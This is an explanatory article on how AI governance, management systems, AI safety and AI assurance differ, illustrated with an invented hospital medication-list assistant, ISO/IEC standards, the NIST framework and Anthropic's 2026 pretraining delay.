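# AI governance, AI safety and AI assurance: how the three differ and how they depend on one another

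## What AI governance, AI safety and AI assurance mean

AI governance, AI safety and AI assurance are different kinds of thing, although people often use the terms interchangeably. AI governance is the set of arrangements by which people in an organisation or a whole society make, authorise and oversee decisions about artificial intelligence, and answer for those decisions. AI safety is the objective that AI systems should not cause unacceptable harm, and also the name of the research field that pursues it. AI assurance is the activity of gathering, judging and reporting evidence so that someone can have justified confidence in a claim, such as the claim that a particular system is safe.

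A management system is the set of policies, roles and repeated procedures by which an organisation pursues the objectives its leaders have set. It sits between those leaders and the AI the organisation uses, and is easy to mistake for AI governance, AI safety or AI assurance. Despite the name, it is not software. For example, a rule that staff must log every new AI tool, a named person who keeps the log and a quarterly meeting to review it would together make up a small part of a management system.

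Governance concerns who decides, the management system concerns how people carry out the work, safety concerns what harm must not happen, and assurance concerns how anyone knows. A good answer to one of these four questions does not answer the next. A company's board may have approved a product with care, recorded the decision and named a responsible director, and the product may still injure people. A system may also be safe while nobody has the evidence to show it, and a cautious buyer then has no more reason to trust it than to trust a dangerous one.

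AI governance and AI assurance are easy to confuse, partly because assurance can be a tool of governance. *Mind the Gap*, a paper from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, describes governments that rely on assessments, audits and certification to govern AI, whether or not they plan to regulate it. Assurance is still separate from the decision it informs, just as an accountant's report is separate from the shareholder vote it may inform.

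### Where the words come from

The term "governance" came to AI from both public policy and corporate governance. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) uses the policy sense, applying the word to laws, regulations, policies, institutions and norms, all of which can set out how people make decisions about AI. For the corporate sense, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO 37000, its guidance on governing organisations of every kind, in 2021. ISO's *Defining good governance*, which explains the standard, describes governance as the systems by which people direct an organisation, oversee it and hold it to account for achieving its purpose. The National Standards Authority of Ireland adds, in its notice of the standard, that managers have a different role from the governing body, which is the group ultimately accountable for an organisation,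 such as its board.

That separation of roles divides governance from the management system, but writers on AI do not always keep to it. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026), for example, describes AI governance as the discipline of listing an organisation's AI systems, classifying their risk, applying controls in proportion and monitoring the systems over time. These are jobs for staff, and a company could do all of them diligently and still leave it unclear who may approve a risky system or who answers when it fails. The description fits a management system better. The paper uses that term for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, which it summarises as a cycle of policies, responsibilities, processes and continual improvement.

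Engineers used the term "safety" before it was applied to AI. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who write technical standards, defines it as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". The definition allows some risk because no design removes every hazard from a product. The guide warns that the public tends to take the word to mean protection from all hazards, and it advises standards writers to avoid using it as an adjective where possible, for example by writing "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet".

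Machine-learning researchers took up the word "safety" later and gave it other senses. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, found that some used it to mean preventing failures due to accidents and others used it to mean alignment, the attempt to steer AI systems towards human values and goals. Some definitions also cover deliberate misuse, as *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) notes. The objective stated above, no unacceptable harm, is close to the engineers' sense. It is difficult to apply because somebody has to decide what "unacceptable" means for each use.

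The term "assurance" comes from accountancy and from safety-critical engineering, which deals with systems whose failure can kill. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) takes its distinction between audit and assurance from accountancy. An audit checks whether a business's statements and records are accurate. Assurance also examines the processes that produced the records, so the assurer gathers feedback from employees, observes how the organisation behaves and reviews its quality controls.

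Engineering definitions of assurance emphasize reasoning. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), an international standard on assurance, takes as its basic concepts a claim about a system and the argument and evidence that support it. Engineers use "assurance" for both the work and its result. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), which builds on the US Defense Department's ethical principles for AI, defines assurance as "grounds for sufficient confidence" that a system will achieve its intended outcomes, within a defined scope, without introducing unacceptable risks.

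On either account, assurance is more than testing. An evaluation, meaning a test or measurement of an AI model or system, supplies evidence, but someone still has to state which claim that evidence supports. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) warns against unfocused tests whose data satisfy a process requirement but inform nobody's judgement. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), a paper on how Chinese engineers should translate these terms, lists what to ask instead of "is it safe?": which claim someone is making, about a system with which boundary, against which class of risk, and on what evidence.

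The meaning of "audit" is less settled. Kim and colleagues describe an audit as a somewhat punitive review, mostly of a system's outcomes after deployment, whereas assurance continues throughout a system's life and aims at improvement. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "audit" for something much closer to Kim and colleagues' "assurance". The audits it proposes for the most advanced AI companies would cover how a company governs itself as well as what it builds, and would continue as its systems change. In both uses, an audit is a systematic examination against stated criteria. An audit in the full sense also needs an examiner who is independent of the work.

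### An invented hospital, its model and its system

In an invented example, a hospital group uses an AI assistant to draft discharge medication lists, which tell patients which medicines to take at home. The assistant drafts 200,000 lists a year, and a clinician checks each one. Most mistakes in a draft would be trivial, but a few could do serious harm, such as a tenfold overdose or the omission of a drug that prevents blood clots.

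The AI model in this case is the trained component, a language model that turns the patient's notes into a draft list. The AI system also includes the software that fetches the notes and passes them to the model, the screen that shows the draft, the data in the patient's record, the clinician and the procedure the clinician follows. The hospital could replace the model and leave everything else alone. It could also keep the model and redesign the screen, perhaps adding a button that accepts the whole list at once, and so change how many errors get through.

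The literature usually defines the system more narrowly. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, screened 896 academic records, kept 37 studies and added definitions from governments, standards bodies and other organisations. They counted 83 definitions of an AI system or a related term and only 43 of an AI model. They propose that a model consists of its trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and its architecture (the structure in which those numbers sit), while a system adds other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes a similar distinction, giving user interfaces and content filters as examples of what a system adds.

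Neither definition mentions the clinician. For questions of harm, there is a good case for the wider boundary, because whether a wrong dose reaches a patient depends on the clinician's check as much as on the model's draft. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states more generally that risks emerge from a model's interactions with people, organisations and other technologies, as well as from the model itself. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for examining one component and treating the result as if it settled the matter for the whole system or organisation. A hospital manager would make this error by treating the supplier's test scores for the language model as the rate at which patients go home with wrong lists.

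The boundary also matters to courts and regulators, who have to decide which party is at fault and what it must change. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of an application called AlienChat of producing obscene material. The court blamed them rather than the underlying model because it found that components of their system had drawn out the behaviour. Italy's data protection authority faced the opposite problem in 2023, when it banned ChatGPT over the personal data that OpenAI had collected to train GPT-3.5, the model behind the service. The service returned after OpenAI added disclosures, but this remedy applied to the system, and the data may have remained embedded in the model.

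### Hazard and risk

A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm. Risk is the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. In the hospital, the hazard is a seriously harmful error that the clinician misses. The hazard is the same whether this happens once in ten years or every afternoon, but the risk is much higher if it happens every afternoon.

Khlaaf illustrates the distinction with a language model. The hazard is that the model's output encodes bias in ways that harm some groups more than others. To arrive at a risk, an assessor has to assign the hazard a severity and a likelihood. Khlaaf uses "critical" and "occasional", where "occasional" means a probability between one in a thousand and one in ten. People also disagree about which harms to count. The ISO/IEC guide includes injury to people and damage to property or the environment, while the *International AI Safety Report* (2025)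 also includes social disruption.

The guide further divides likelihood into exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. For the hospital, these are how many patients go home with a list, how often a serious error gets past the clinician, and how likely a pharmacist or the patient is to notice it in time.

Some made-up rates show how the parts combine. Suppose that one draft in 1,000 contains a seriously harmful error and that clinicians miss one such error in ten. Then

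200,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/10 = 20

so 20 lists a year leave the hospital with a serious error on them. Now suppose that the wards get busier, clinicians check faster and they miss one error in four. The figure rises to 50. The model has not changed at all, and a test of the model alone would give the same result as before. The figure is also only part of the risk, since it leaves out how many of those errors go on to injure someone and how badly.

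Whether 20 is too many depends on the tolerable risk, which is the level of risk that those entitled to decide have accepted for a given use. The ISO/IEC guide bases this level on society's current values and advises reviewing it as technology and knowledge improve. A hospital might reasonably want to know how many serious errors its doctors made when they wrote the lists unaided, but a drop from that number would not by itself make the new one acceptable.

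The hospital group in the example starts without any of these figures. It has an assistant, a checking step and four questions to answer. Who decides whether the wards may use the assistant, and who can order them to stop? How do people do the daily work, including training clinicians, recording the errors they catch and responding when the supplier changes the model? What harm must not happen, and how many cases across 200,000 lists would be too many? How can anyone tell whether that harm is happening, when the errors that matter most are the ones the clinician missed?

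## Governance: who decides about AI and who answers for it

The hospital group's board must decide whether the wards may use the assistant and who can order them to stop. Laws on patient data and negligence limit what the board may allow, and patients, clinicians and funders want different things from it. Managers bring it information, such as a proposal to buy the assistant or a count of the errors that clinicians caught last month. The board must turn all this into decisions that other people can act on: an objective (faster discharges, say), a limit on the risk it will accept in pursuing it, a list of who may decide what, and the name of someone who answers for the result.

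A decision right is the authority to make a particular kind of decision. One person can hold it while another is accountable. A ward manager may have the right to switch the assistant off for a night, but the board still answers for what happened to patients before then.

### Public and organisational governance

A board's decisions about its own organisation are organisational governance. Public governance applies to a whole society, or to several, and comes from parliaments, regulators, courts and international bodies. It also includes norms, which people follow even though breaking them carries no legal penalty. A recent example is the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles for responsible AI development. The Ditchley Foundation drafted them after King Charles III invited interested parties to a meeting in Scotland. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier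 model developers* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft as reported signatories.

Public governance can forbid organisations from doing things, and it can also determine which roles must exist inside a company. The European Union has a code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from the European Commission's digital department, explains that a developer must allocate four responsibilities for large-scale risks: overseeing how the company handles them, owning them, supporting and monitoring that work, and providing assurance about it. The developer can choose who fills these roles but must give them enough staff, money, information and computing power.

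California has done something similar with a single company. When OpenAI reorganised in 2025, it signed a memorandum with the state's attorney general. According to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the memorandum gives OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee explicit authority to halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds. If OpenAI had granted that power only through its own policy, it could have revoked it without asking anyone.

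Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains its rules for handling catastrophic risks, is a policy of that kind. Anthropic describes it as voluntary, and three new versions took effect between late April and early July 2026. Voluntary rules can still influence later laws. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that 11 other companies adopted similar frameworks, which became a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act, laws that now bind the companies.

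People disagree about how much a company can govern itself without such laws. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared independent monitoring of Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to bank supervision. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank regulators have an effect only because serious government penalties back them up. The objection seems right in the most important case, when a monitor finds something the company would rather not pay to fix. It is weaker when the company wants to know about a problem and would act on it without the threat of penalties.

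### Evaluate, direct and monitor

ISO/IEC 38500, the international standard for governing information technology, divides a board's work into three tasks. When it first appeared in 2008, the Year 2000 problem and similar failures had already made IT a concern for company leaders as well as technicians, according to *Governance of AI by organisations* by the law firm CMS.

In the 2015 edition, the tasks are to evaluate, direct and monitor. A board evaluates when it judges how the organisation uses technology now and how it might use it in future, including any proposals from managers. It directs when it sets strategy and policy and makes particular people responsible for carrying them out. It monitors when it checks whether the results match the strategy and whether people are following the policy and the law. The board then uses what it learns from monitoring in its next evaluation.

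ISO/IEC's *Governance implications of the use of artificial intelligence by organizations* (ISO/IEC 38507, 2022) applies this approach to AI, both in organisations that develop it and in those that only use it. It groups the board's practices under direction, oversight, evaluation and reporting. Reporting means showing stakeholders that the people accountable for AI are governing it effectively.

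According to ISO/IEC 38507, a board's existing arrangements for IT are not enough for AI, partly because instructions written for people can fail when software has to follow them. A clerk understands "defer credit repayment until after the holidays" from the context, but the instruction is too imprecise for an AI system to carry out correctly. Another reason is that a system that keeps learning can change faster than people can check its compliance.

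The standard also warns boards against attributing human characteristics to AI and against treating the system as responsible. Directors answer for decisions their organisation makes through AI, just as they answer for decisions its staff make. If they fail to provide enough care, guidance, training or oversight, they can face a penalty, removal from office or legal action.

### Where governing ends and managing begins

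ISO/IEC 38507 draws the line at the choice of means. The governing body sets the organisation's purpose, approves its strategies and gives guidance on AI. Which AI system to use is a management decision within that guidance. Accountability does not move with the decision: in the standard's words, it "cannot be delegated". In the hospital, the work might divide like this:

| Task | The board | The managers |
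|---|---|---|
| Evaluate | Judges whether the assistant's benefits justify its risks | Compare suppliers and estimate costs and error rates |
| Direct | Sets the limit on harm and names who may suspend the assistant | Choose the product, train clinicians and design the checking step |
| Monitor | Compares results with the limit and decides whether to change course | Count and investigate errors, and report them to the board |

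The size of a decision does not determine whether it belongs to the board or to managers. A choice between two suppliers might involve millions of pounds and still belong to managers. Only the board may raise the limit on serious errors from two a year to three, although this changes just one word in a policy.

The line matters most when managers cannot do what the board has asked. Suppose they can stay within the limit only by having two clinicians check every list, and the budget will not cover it. They have to go back to the board rather than quietly loosen the limit themselves. The board can then provide more money, accept more risk or give up the assistant. In a small company the same three people may be both directors and managers, but they still need to know which job they are doing when they make a decision like this.

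Some scholarly definitions of AI governance blur this line, as *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* does. *Defining Organizational AI Governance* (Mäntymäki et al., 2022) defines it as a system of rules, practices, processes and technological tools for keeping an organisation's use of AI in line with its strategies, objectives and values, the law, and the ethical principles it has adopted. This definition suits the hospital well and makes clear that governance serves purposes someone has already chosen. But the processes and tools would also include most of a management system, and the definition does not mention who answers when they fail.

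The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, goes further and applies governance to the life cycle of the AI system, from the training data through the model to its outputs. Its examples include cleaning data and testing a system before deployment.

Dafoe's *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* (2018) uses "AI governance" in a much broader sense, for a field of research on how humanity can best manage the transition to advanced AI. It divides the field into the technical landscape, the politics of AI and the question of what ideal governance would look like. A researcher in this field might study competition between states to build powerful AI, and would have little to say about a discharge list. Dafoe is describing a field of study, and Mäntymäki and colleagues are describing an organisation's internal arrangements, so they hardly disagree. But someone who cites one can easily misunderstand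 someone who cites the other.

### Anthropic's delayed training run

In November 2026 Anthropic exercised an unusual decision right when it voluntarily delayed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) reported that the delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) described this and other steps Anthropic had already taken voluntarily, and proposed principles for a law on the most advanced AI.

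Anthropic wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, the trained numbers a thief would need to copy the model. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

It is harder to say who decided on the delay. The paragraph announcing it, reproduced on the forum LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), says "we recently decided" without naming a person or body. Anthropic's published rules narrow the possibilities. Its Responsible Scaling Policy gives the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer the final say on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on the resulting development or release plans, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026).

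Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve a decision to go ahead if the case for it relies heavily on the argument that the company adds relatively little to the risks other companies' AI already poses. A decision to wait may not need the same approvals. According to Anthropic (2026), the Trust's members hold no equity in the company and are independent of its management and investors. The Trust can appoint and remove four of the seven directors.

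Stokel-Walker found that the prospectus Anthropic issued before it sold shares to the public does not make it obvious who has the final say on releasing a powerful but potentially dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, had seen no explicit requirement to defer to the board. This is compatible with Sharma's account, because the names come from the separate policy. The right to make this important decision therefore rests on a document that Anthropic calls voluntary.

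Someone set a standard, judged that the company did not yet meet it and held back an expensive project. Whoever made the decision, it is some evidence of how Anthropic is run, but it cannot show that the next model will be safe, because that model's pretraining has not begun. Judging the model's safety would require the results of the work done during the delay and then tests of the model itself.

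The delay is questionable evidence even about the company. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. An outsider would have to see the original schedule to rule that out.

Anthropic delayed one training run but continued its other research and development. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would slow the arrival of dangerous AI by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland adds that the group's model probably underestimates the effect slightly.

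The group expects more from a separate experiment at Anthropic. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on more capable successors. Lifland predicts that this practice would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks if it continued throughout the rapid AI-driven progress that the group forecasts.

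The estimate of two to three days measures speed, but Anthropic gave security and alignment as its main reasons. Six weeks could be well spent on both even if dangerous capabilities arrived only slightly later. Lifland's group would prefer to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and negotiate an international slowdown, and almost any delay at one company will look small compared with that.

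### The hospital board's limit

The hospital's board decides to accept at most two seriously harmful missed errors a year, and it names the chief medical officer as the person who may suspend the assistant. At the rates assumed earlier, 20 lists a year would leave the hospital with such an error, so the assistant is nowhere near good enough yet. To meet the limit, the chance that a draft contains a serious error, multiplied by the chance that the clinician misses it, can be no higher than

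2 / 200,000 = 1/100,000

If one draft in 1,000 contains a serious error, clinicians must miss no more than one in 100 of those errors, down from one in ten, to keep uncaught errors to one in 100,000 drafts. If clinicians still miss one in ten, no more than one draft in 10,000 can contain a serious error. Managers can improve either rate or both.

Tests can estimate how many errors get through, and a study could find out how many errors doctors make unaided, but no test could have produced the number two. Suppose this research were perfect and every director accepted it. Doctors working alone send 30 seriously wrong lists home each year, and the assistant saves three minutes a list, or 10,000 hours of clinicians' time a year.

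One director might still insist on a limit close to zero, because the hospital would be choosing to introduce a new source of error. Another might accept 15, because that would halve the present harm and the hours saved would help other patients. More data about the assistant would not settle their disagreement, which is about how to weigh one patient's injury against another's benefit and what the hospital owes to someone who goes home with the wrong dose.

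Setting a limit by cost-benefit calculation still requires a judgement. An economist could work out the limit at which the benefits outweigh the harms by the most, but only after somebody has chosen a value for each injury and each hour saved.

Facts and the law still constrain the board's choice. If no available system can meet a limit, setting that limit amounts to a ban, and the board ought to know that beforehand. The law may also allow less risk than the board would like. ISO/IEC 38507 uses "risk appetite" for the amount and type of risk an organisation is willing to pursue or retain, but a hospital's risk appetite does not entitle it to break its duties to patients.

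### How governance fails

The assistant could easily end up with no owner. The IT department buys it, the pharmacy is responsible for medicines and the wards use it every day, so each could reasonably think that someone else should answer for the assistant's errors. ISO/IEC 38507 lists this kind of gap among the problems that new technology brings, where boards omit oversight of AI or fail to include it in their existing governance. A board that blames the software for a wrong dose leaves the same gap, because software cannot be held accountable to a patient's family.

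An owner also needs the power to stop things. OpenAI's board had the legal authority to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, and used it in November 2023. Employees revolted, investors applied heavy pressure, and four days later Altman was back and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving. Stokel-Walker notes that an independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about AI safety. The episode is therefore weak evidence about how a board would fare if it tried to stop a dangerous model, but it shows that a formal right may have little effect when the people a board depends on refuse to cooperate.

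Sharma recommends that boards settle in advance who can impose a pause, what evidence triggers it, what must change before work restarts and who can override it. Sharma also advises boards to have the finance chief model a 90-day delay before they approve a launch, to find out whether the company could afford to pause. The hospital has a similar problem with staff. It discharges nearly 550 patients a day with these lists. If it has cut doctors' hours because the assistant saves time, the chief medical officer may be unable to suspend the assistant without leaving patients stuck on the wards.

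Ignoring a pause must also have consequences, and someone must be able to enforce them. Sharma points out that Anthropic's outside shareholders can sue to enforce the agreement behind the Long-Term Benefit Trust only if they have held at least 10% of a certain class of voting power for a year. Most investors will have to rely on others with enforcement rights, such as the trustees or the company itself.

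Limits can also be too vague to check. If the hospital's board had asked managers to keep serious errors "to a minimum", the managers could have reported success at 20 a year or at 50. As ABC News reports it, Anthropic's condition for resuming pretraining has a similar weakness, because outsiders cannot measure the company's satisfaction with its own progress.

"At most two a year" could mean that the hospital must never have a year with three or more such errors, or that the long-run average must not exceed two. If the average is exactly two and the errors occur independently, chance will bring three or more in about one year in three. The chief medical officer would have to suspend the assistant in those years under the first reading, but under the second it might be working as the board intended. The board has to say which it means before the first bad year, while nobody has a reason to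 prefer the more convenient reading.

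## Management systems: how decisions become routine work

The hospital's board has set a limit of two serious missed errors a year, but that limit doesn't show a clinician with six patients waiting to go home how to check a list. Someone has to decide on a method, teach it to new staff, notice when the checking gets worse and fix it. A management system is the standing arrangement for this work.

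Without a management system, the check would probably get worse over time. At the rates assumed earlier, 200 of the 200,000 drafts a year contain a serious error. If 200 clinicians share the work equally, each reads 1,000 drafts a year and comes across one such error on average. It is hard to keep reading carefully when the last 900 drafts were fine. Experienced staff also leave, wards get busier and the supplier updates the model. The hospital could lose most of the benefit of the check without anyone deciding to drop it.

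The hospital can lose evidence just as easily. If the software saves only the final list, nobody can later tell whether an error came from the assistant's draft or from the clinician, or count how often clinicians corrected the assistant. The hospital cannot create those records after a patient has been harmed.

### Plan, do, check, act

ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, came out in December 2023. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* explains that the standard shares its structure with ISO 9001, on quality, and ISO/IEC 27001, on information security. An organisation that already runs a management system based on either of those standards can therefore extend it to cover AI.

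The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10, and they follow a cycle that managers know as "plan, do, check, act". An organisation plans its work, does it, checks the results and acts on what it finds, and then the cycle begins again. In the hospital it might look like this:

| Stage | Clauses | What the hospital does |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | 4 (context), 5 (leadership), 6 (planning), 7 (support) | Decides which wards and tools to cover, adopts an AI policy, assigns roles, assesses risks, sets objectives and trains staff |
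| Do | 8 (operation) | Runs the checking procedure and controls any changes to it |
| Check | 9 (performance evaluation) | Measures missed errors, audits its own work and reviews the results with senior managers |
| Act | 10 (improvement) | Finds the causes of failures and corrects them |

Planning includes two assessments that are easy to confuse. The organisation uses the risk assessment to identify what could stop it from meeting its objectives for AI, how likely that is and how bad it would be. It uses the impact assessment to identify what a system could do to individuals, groups and society. A hospital that did only the risk assessment might rank the discharge assistant below a billing tool, because a billing error could cost it millions. The impact assessment should show that a patient who lives alone and cannot read the list is unlikely to notice a wrong dose.

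The organisation then chooses controls, which are measures that reduce a risk or keep it from growing. Annex A of the standard lists 38 controls under nine objectives, covering areas such as data, suppliers and the life cycle of AI systems. The organisation compares its choices with this list and writes a statement of applicability, which records the controls it uses and its reasons for leaving out the others. Two organisations can therefore meet the standard with different controls.

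### One control, from policy to record

One of the Annex A controls requires an organisation to make sure that people follow the intended use set out in an AI system's documentation. For example, if the supplier's documentation says that a clinician must check every draft, the hospital's policy contains a rule that no list goes to a patient until a clinician has compared it with the patient's notes.

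The chief pharmacist is responsible for the procedure that puts this rule into practice. The screen shows each medicine in the draft beside the entry in the notes that supports it. It also shows any medicine in the notes that the draft leaves out. The clinician confirms the medicines one at a time, because an accept-all button would let a tired person skip the comparison. New clinicians practise on old cases before they check real drafts. When the supplier changes the model, the pharmacy runs the new version on a fixed set of past cases before the wards may use it.

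For every list, the software saves a record of the draft, the clinician's name and changes, the time the check took and the version of the model. An investigator can use this record to trace an error, and an auditor can use it to confirm that someone carried out the check. The record is poor evidence that the check was done well, because a clinician who confirms twelve medicines without reading them leaves much the same entry as one who checks carefully.

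So the hospital also has to estimate how many errors clinicians miss, and it cannot get this from the errors they catch. One method is to plant some. The software adds a known error to a real draft and blocks the list from release until someone has taken the error out. (Planting errors creates a hazard of its own, which managers would need to assess before they began.)

Say the hospital plants 300 errors a quarter. If the assistant makes one serious error in 1,000 drafts, the board's limit requires clinicians to miss no more than one in 100. Clinicians who missed exactly one in 100 would catch all 300 planted errors with a probability of only

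0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

so a quarter without any misses is good evidence that they are within the limit. The planting probably improves the checking too. Clinicians would otherwise face about 50 serious errors a quarter between them, and now they face 350, which gives them more reason to stay alert. The measured rate may hold only for as long as the planting continues.

Now suppose clinicians miss two planted errors in the autumn and 20 in the winter. At the winter rate of one in 15, about 13 real errors a year would get through. The chief pharmacist has to tell the chief medical officer, who can suspend the assistant. The chief pharmacist must also find out what went wrong. Most of the misses come from two wards where one clinician checks both wards' lists after six in the evening. Managers move those discharges to the afternoon, and the next quarter's results show whether the change worked.

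This work is simple, and it is valuable because it happens every quarter, even when everyone is busy and nothing seems to be wrong.

### The NIST framework

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) organises similar work in another way. Its AI Risk Management Framework, released in January 2023, is voluntary guidance, and no one can gain a certificate for following it. It has four functions:

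- **Map:** work out what a system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong.
- **Measure:** estimate the risks and track them.
- **Manage:** decide which risks to deal with first, and deal with them.
- **Govern:** maintain the policies, roles and culture that the rest of the work depends on.

*Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* matches Govern with the ISO/IEC 42001 clauses on leadership and context. Despite its name, much of this function would fall to the hospital's managers rather than its board. The managers would, for example, keep an inventory of AI tools and train the people who use them.

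In July 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI, which produces text or images. It covers twelve areas of risk and suggests more than 200 actions for managing them. The hospital could use the profile to find risks it had overlooked and then handle them through its ISO/IEC 42001 system.

### Managing risk and assessing it

A risk assessment covers a particular system at a particular time. A simple risk assessment produced the estimate that 20 seriously wrong lists leave the hospital each year. Risk management is the continuing work of deciding which systems to assess, comparing the results, spending money and staff time on the worst risks, and checking whether that helped.

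An organisation needs both, because assessments that are sound individually can still result in a bad overall plan. Suppose the hospital uses three AI tools, each judged acceptable on the assumption that the ward pharmacist will spend three hours a day reviewing its output. The reviews would take nine hours in total, but the pharmacist works an eight-hour day. Nobody who studies one tool at a time will find the problem. The three tools may also run on the same supplier's model, in which case one faulty update could make them all worse at once.

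Good risk management does not guarantee a correct assessment either. The hospital could have a full inventory, trained staff and well-run quarterly meetings, and still rely on a badly wrong estimate of how many errors its clinicians miss.

### How an organisation gets a certificate

An organisation can follow ISO/IEC 42001 without involving anyone else. If it wants a certificate, it hires a third party, called a certification body, to audit its management system and decide whether the system meets the standard. Accreditation bodies examine certification bodies for competence and impartiality, so that customers have some reason to trust them.

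A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006 (2025), sets out what certifiers of AI management systems must do, and accreditation bodies can use it as criteria for accrediting them. It adds rules about AI to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifying management systems. India's accreditation board, NABCB, reproduces the clauses of both standards in a checklist for certifiers, the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report*.

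The rules are meant to keep certifiers independent and competent. A certifier may not advise its clients on managing AI or carry out their internal audits. The people who did the audit may not decide whether to grant the certificate. Each auditor must have at least four years of full-time work in IT or data protection and at least one year of experience with AI.

The first audit has two stages. In stage 1 the auditors study the design of the management system on paper and judge whether the client is ready for stage 2. In stage 2 they interview staff, watch them work and read records to find out whether the client follows its own policies and whether the system works in practice. At the hospital they might pick 40 discharge lists, ask to see the log entry for each and then watch a clinician check a draft. They cannot look at everything, and their report must include a disclaimer that they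 worked from a sample.

Auditors do not always get to examine the inner workings of the AI model. Before the audit, the client may say that some information, such as source code or raw data, is too sensitive to share. The certifier then decides whether it can audit adequately without that information. If it cannot, it must not go ahead until the client arranges access.

A certificate normally lasts three years. The auditors return at least once each calendar year between full audits for a surveillance audit, which need not cover the whole system but must cover the client's internal audits, complaint handling, any changes it has made and its response to earlier findings. A full recertification audit follows in the third year. The certifier must suspend the certificate if the client seriously or persistently fails to meet the requirements, or refuses to allow the audits.

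### What the certificate proves

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is evidence that an organisation's way of managing AI met the standard, as far as the auditors could tell from their sample. It does not show that any of the organisation's products is safe, lawful or fair.

The text of ISO/IEC 42006 supports this reading. Clause 8.2.2 requires every certificate to state that it "does not authorize the labelling of products, processes and services". ISO/IEC 17021-1 adds that clients may not put the certifier's mark on a product or its packaging, or use it in any other way that might suggest the product itself conforms. A note in the same standard says that a management system audit "is not a legal compliance audit". Auditors must judge whether the management system can keep the client within the law, but not whether a given product complies.

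Checking whether an AI system is fair requires testing the system itself. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026) assessed a facial emotion recognition model that the researchers had rebuilt from one used in an art installation. They used a catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, with questions about an individual AI system's properties. The original data had too little information about race and age to show whether the model worked equally well for different groups, so the researchers had to adapt other datasets to find out. Technical testing then exposed further problems, including inconsistent performance. An auditor working to ISO/IEC 42001 would ask whether the organisation had a process for finding such problems, and could be satisfied without running the model.

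The certificate is still evidence of more than good paperwork, because ISO/IEC 42006 requires the audit to determine whether the management system is effective and whether the client has achieved the objectives it set for the system. If the hospital has made its limit of two errors a year one of those objectives, the auditors should ask for the results of the planted errors. But the client chooses the objectives, so a hospital that set its limit at 50 errors a year and stayed below it could pass the same test.

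The client also proposes what the certificate will cover. According to AIQI Consortium's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*, an organisation can certify a single department, and a new company may be able to get a certificate before it is fully operational if its procedures are in place. Certifying a company that early is hard to reconcile with an audit that must establish whether the client has achieved its objectives, because a company that has barely started has few results to assess.

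Anyone who relies on a certificate should read its scope and statement of applicability. A certificate for the hospital group's radiology department would not be evidence about discharge lists.

### An invented company that mostly conforms

*CEDAR-42001* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2026) offers a way to see how far meeting the standard can differ from having strong practices. It breaks clauses 4 to 10 into 159 audit questions. For each question, an assessor records the evidence and makes a series of judgements about it. Fixed rules then turn those judgements into a finding, such as "conformity" or "major nonconformity".

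In a further stage, the assessor rates how well developed each practice is, scoring it from 0 to 4 on five qualities: traceability of evidence, consistency of use, monitoring, improvement, and connection with the other parts of the system it affects. A practice has "high assurance" if its average score for monitoring, improvement and connection is at least 2.5.

The researchers tried this on Meridian Robotics, a fictional company with a fleet of autonomous mobile robots, and wrote a full set of documents for the company. Of the 159 answers, 143 (89.9%) conformed to the standard, but only 49 of those 143 (34.3%) reached high assurance.

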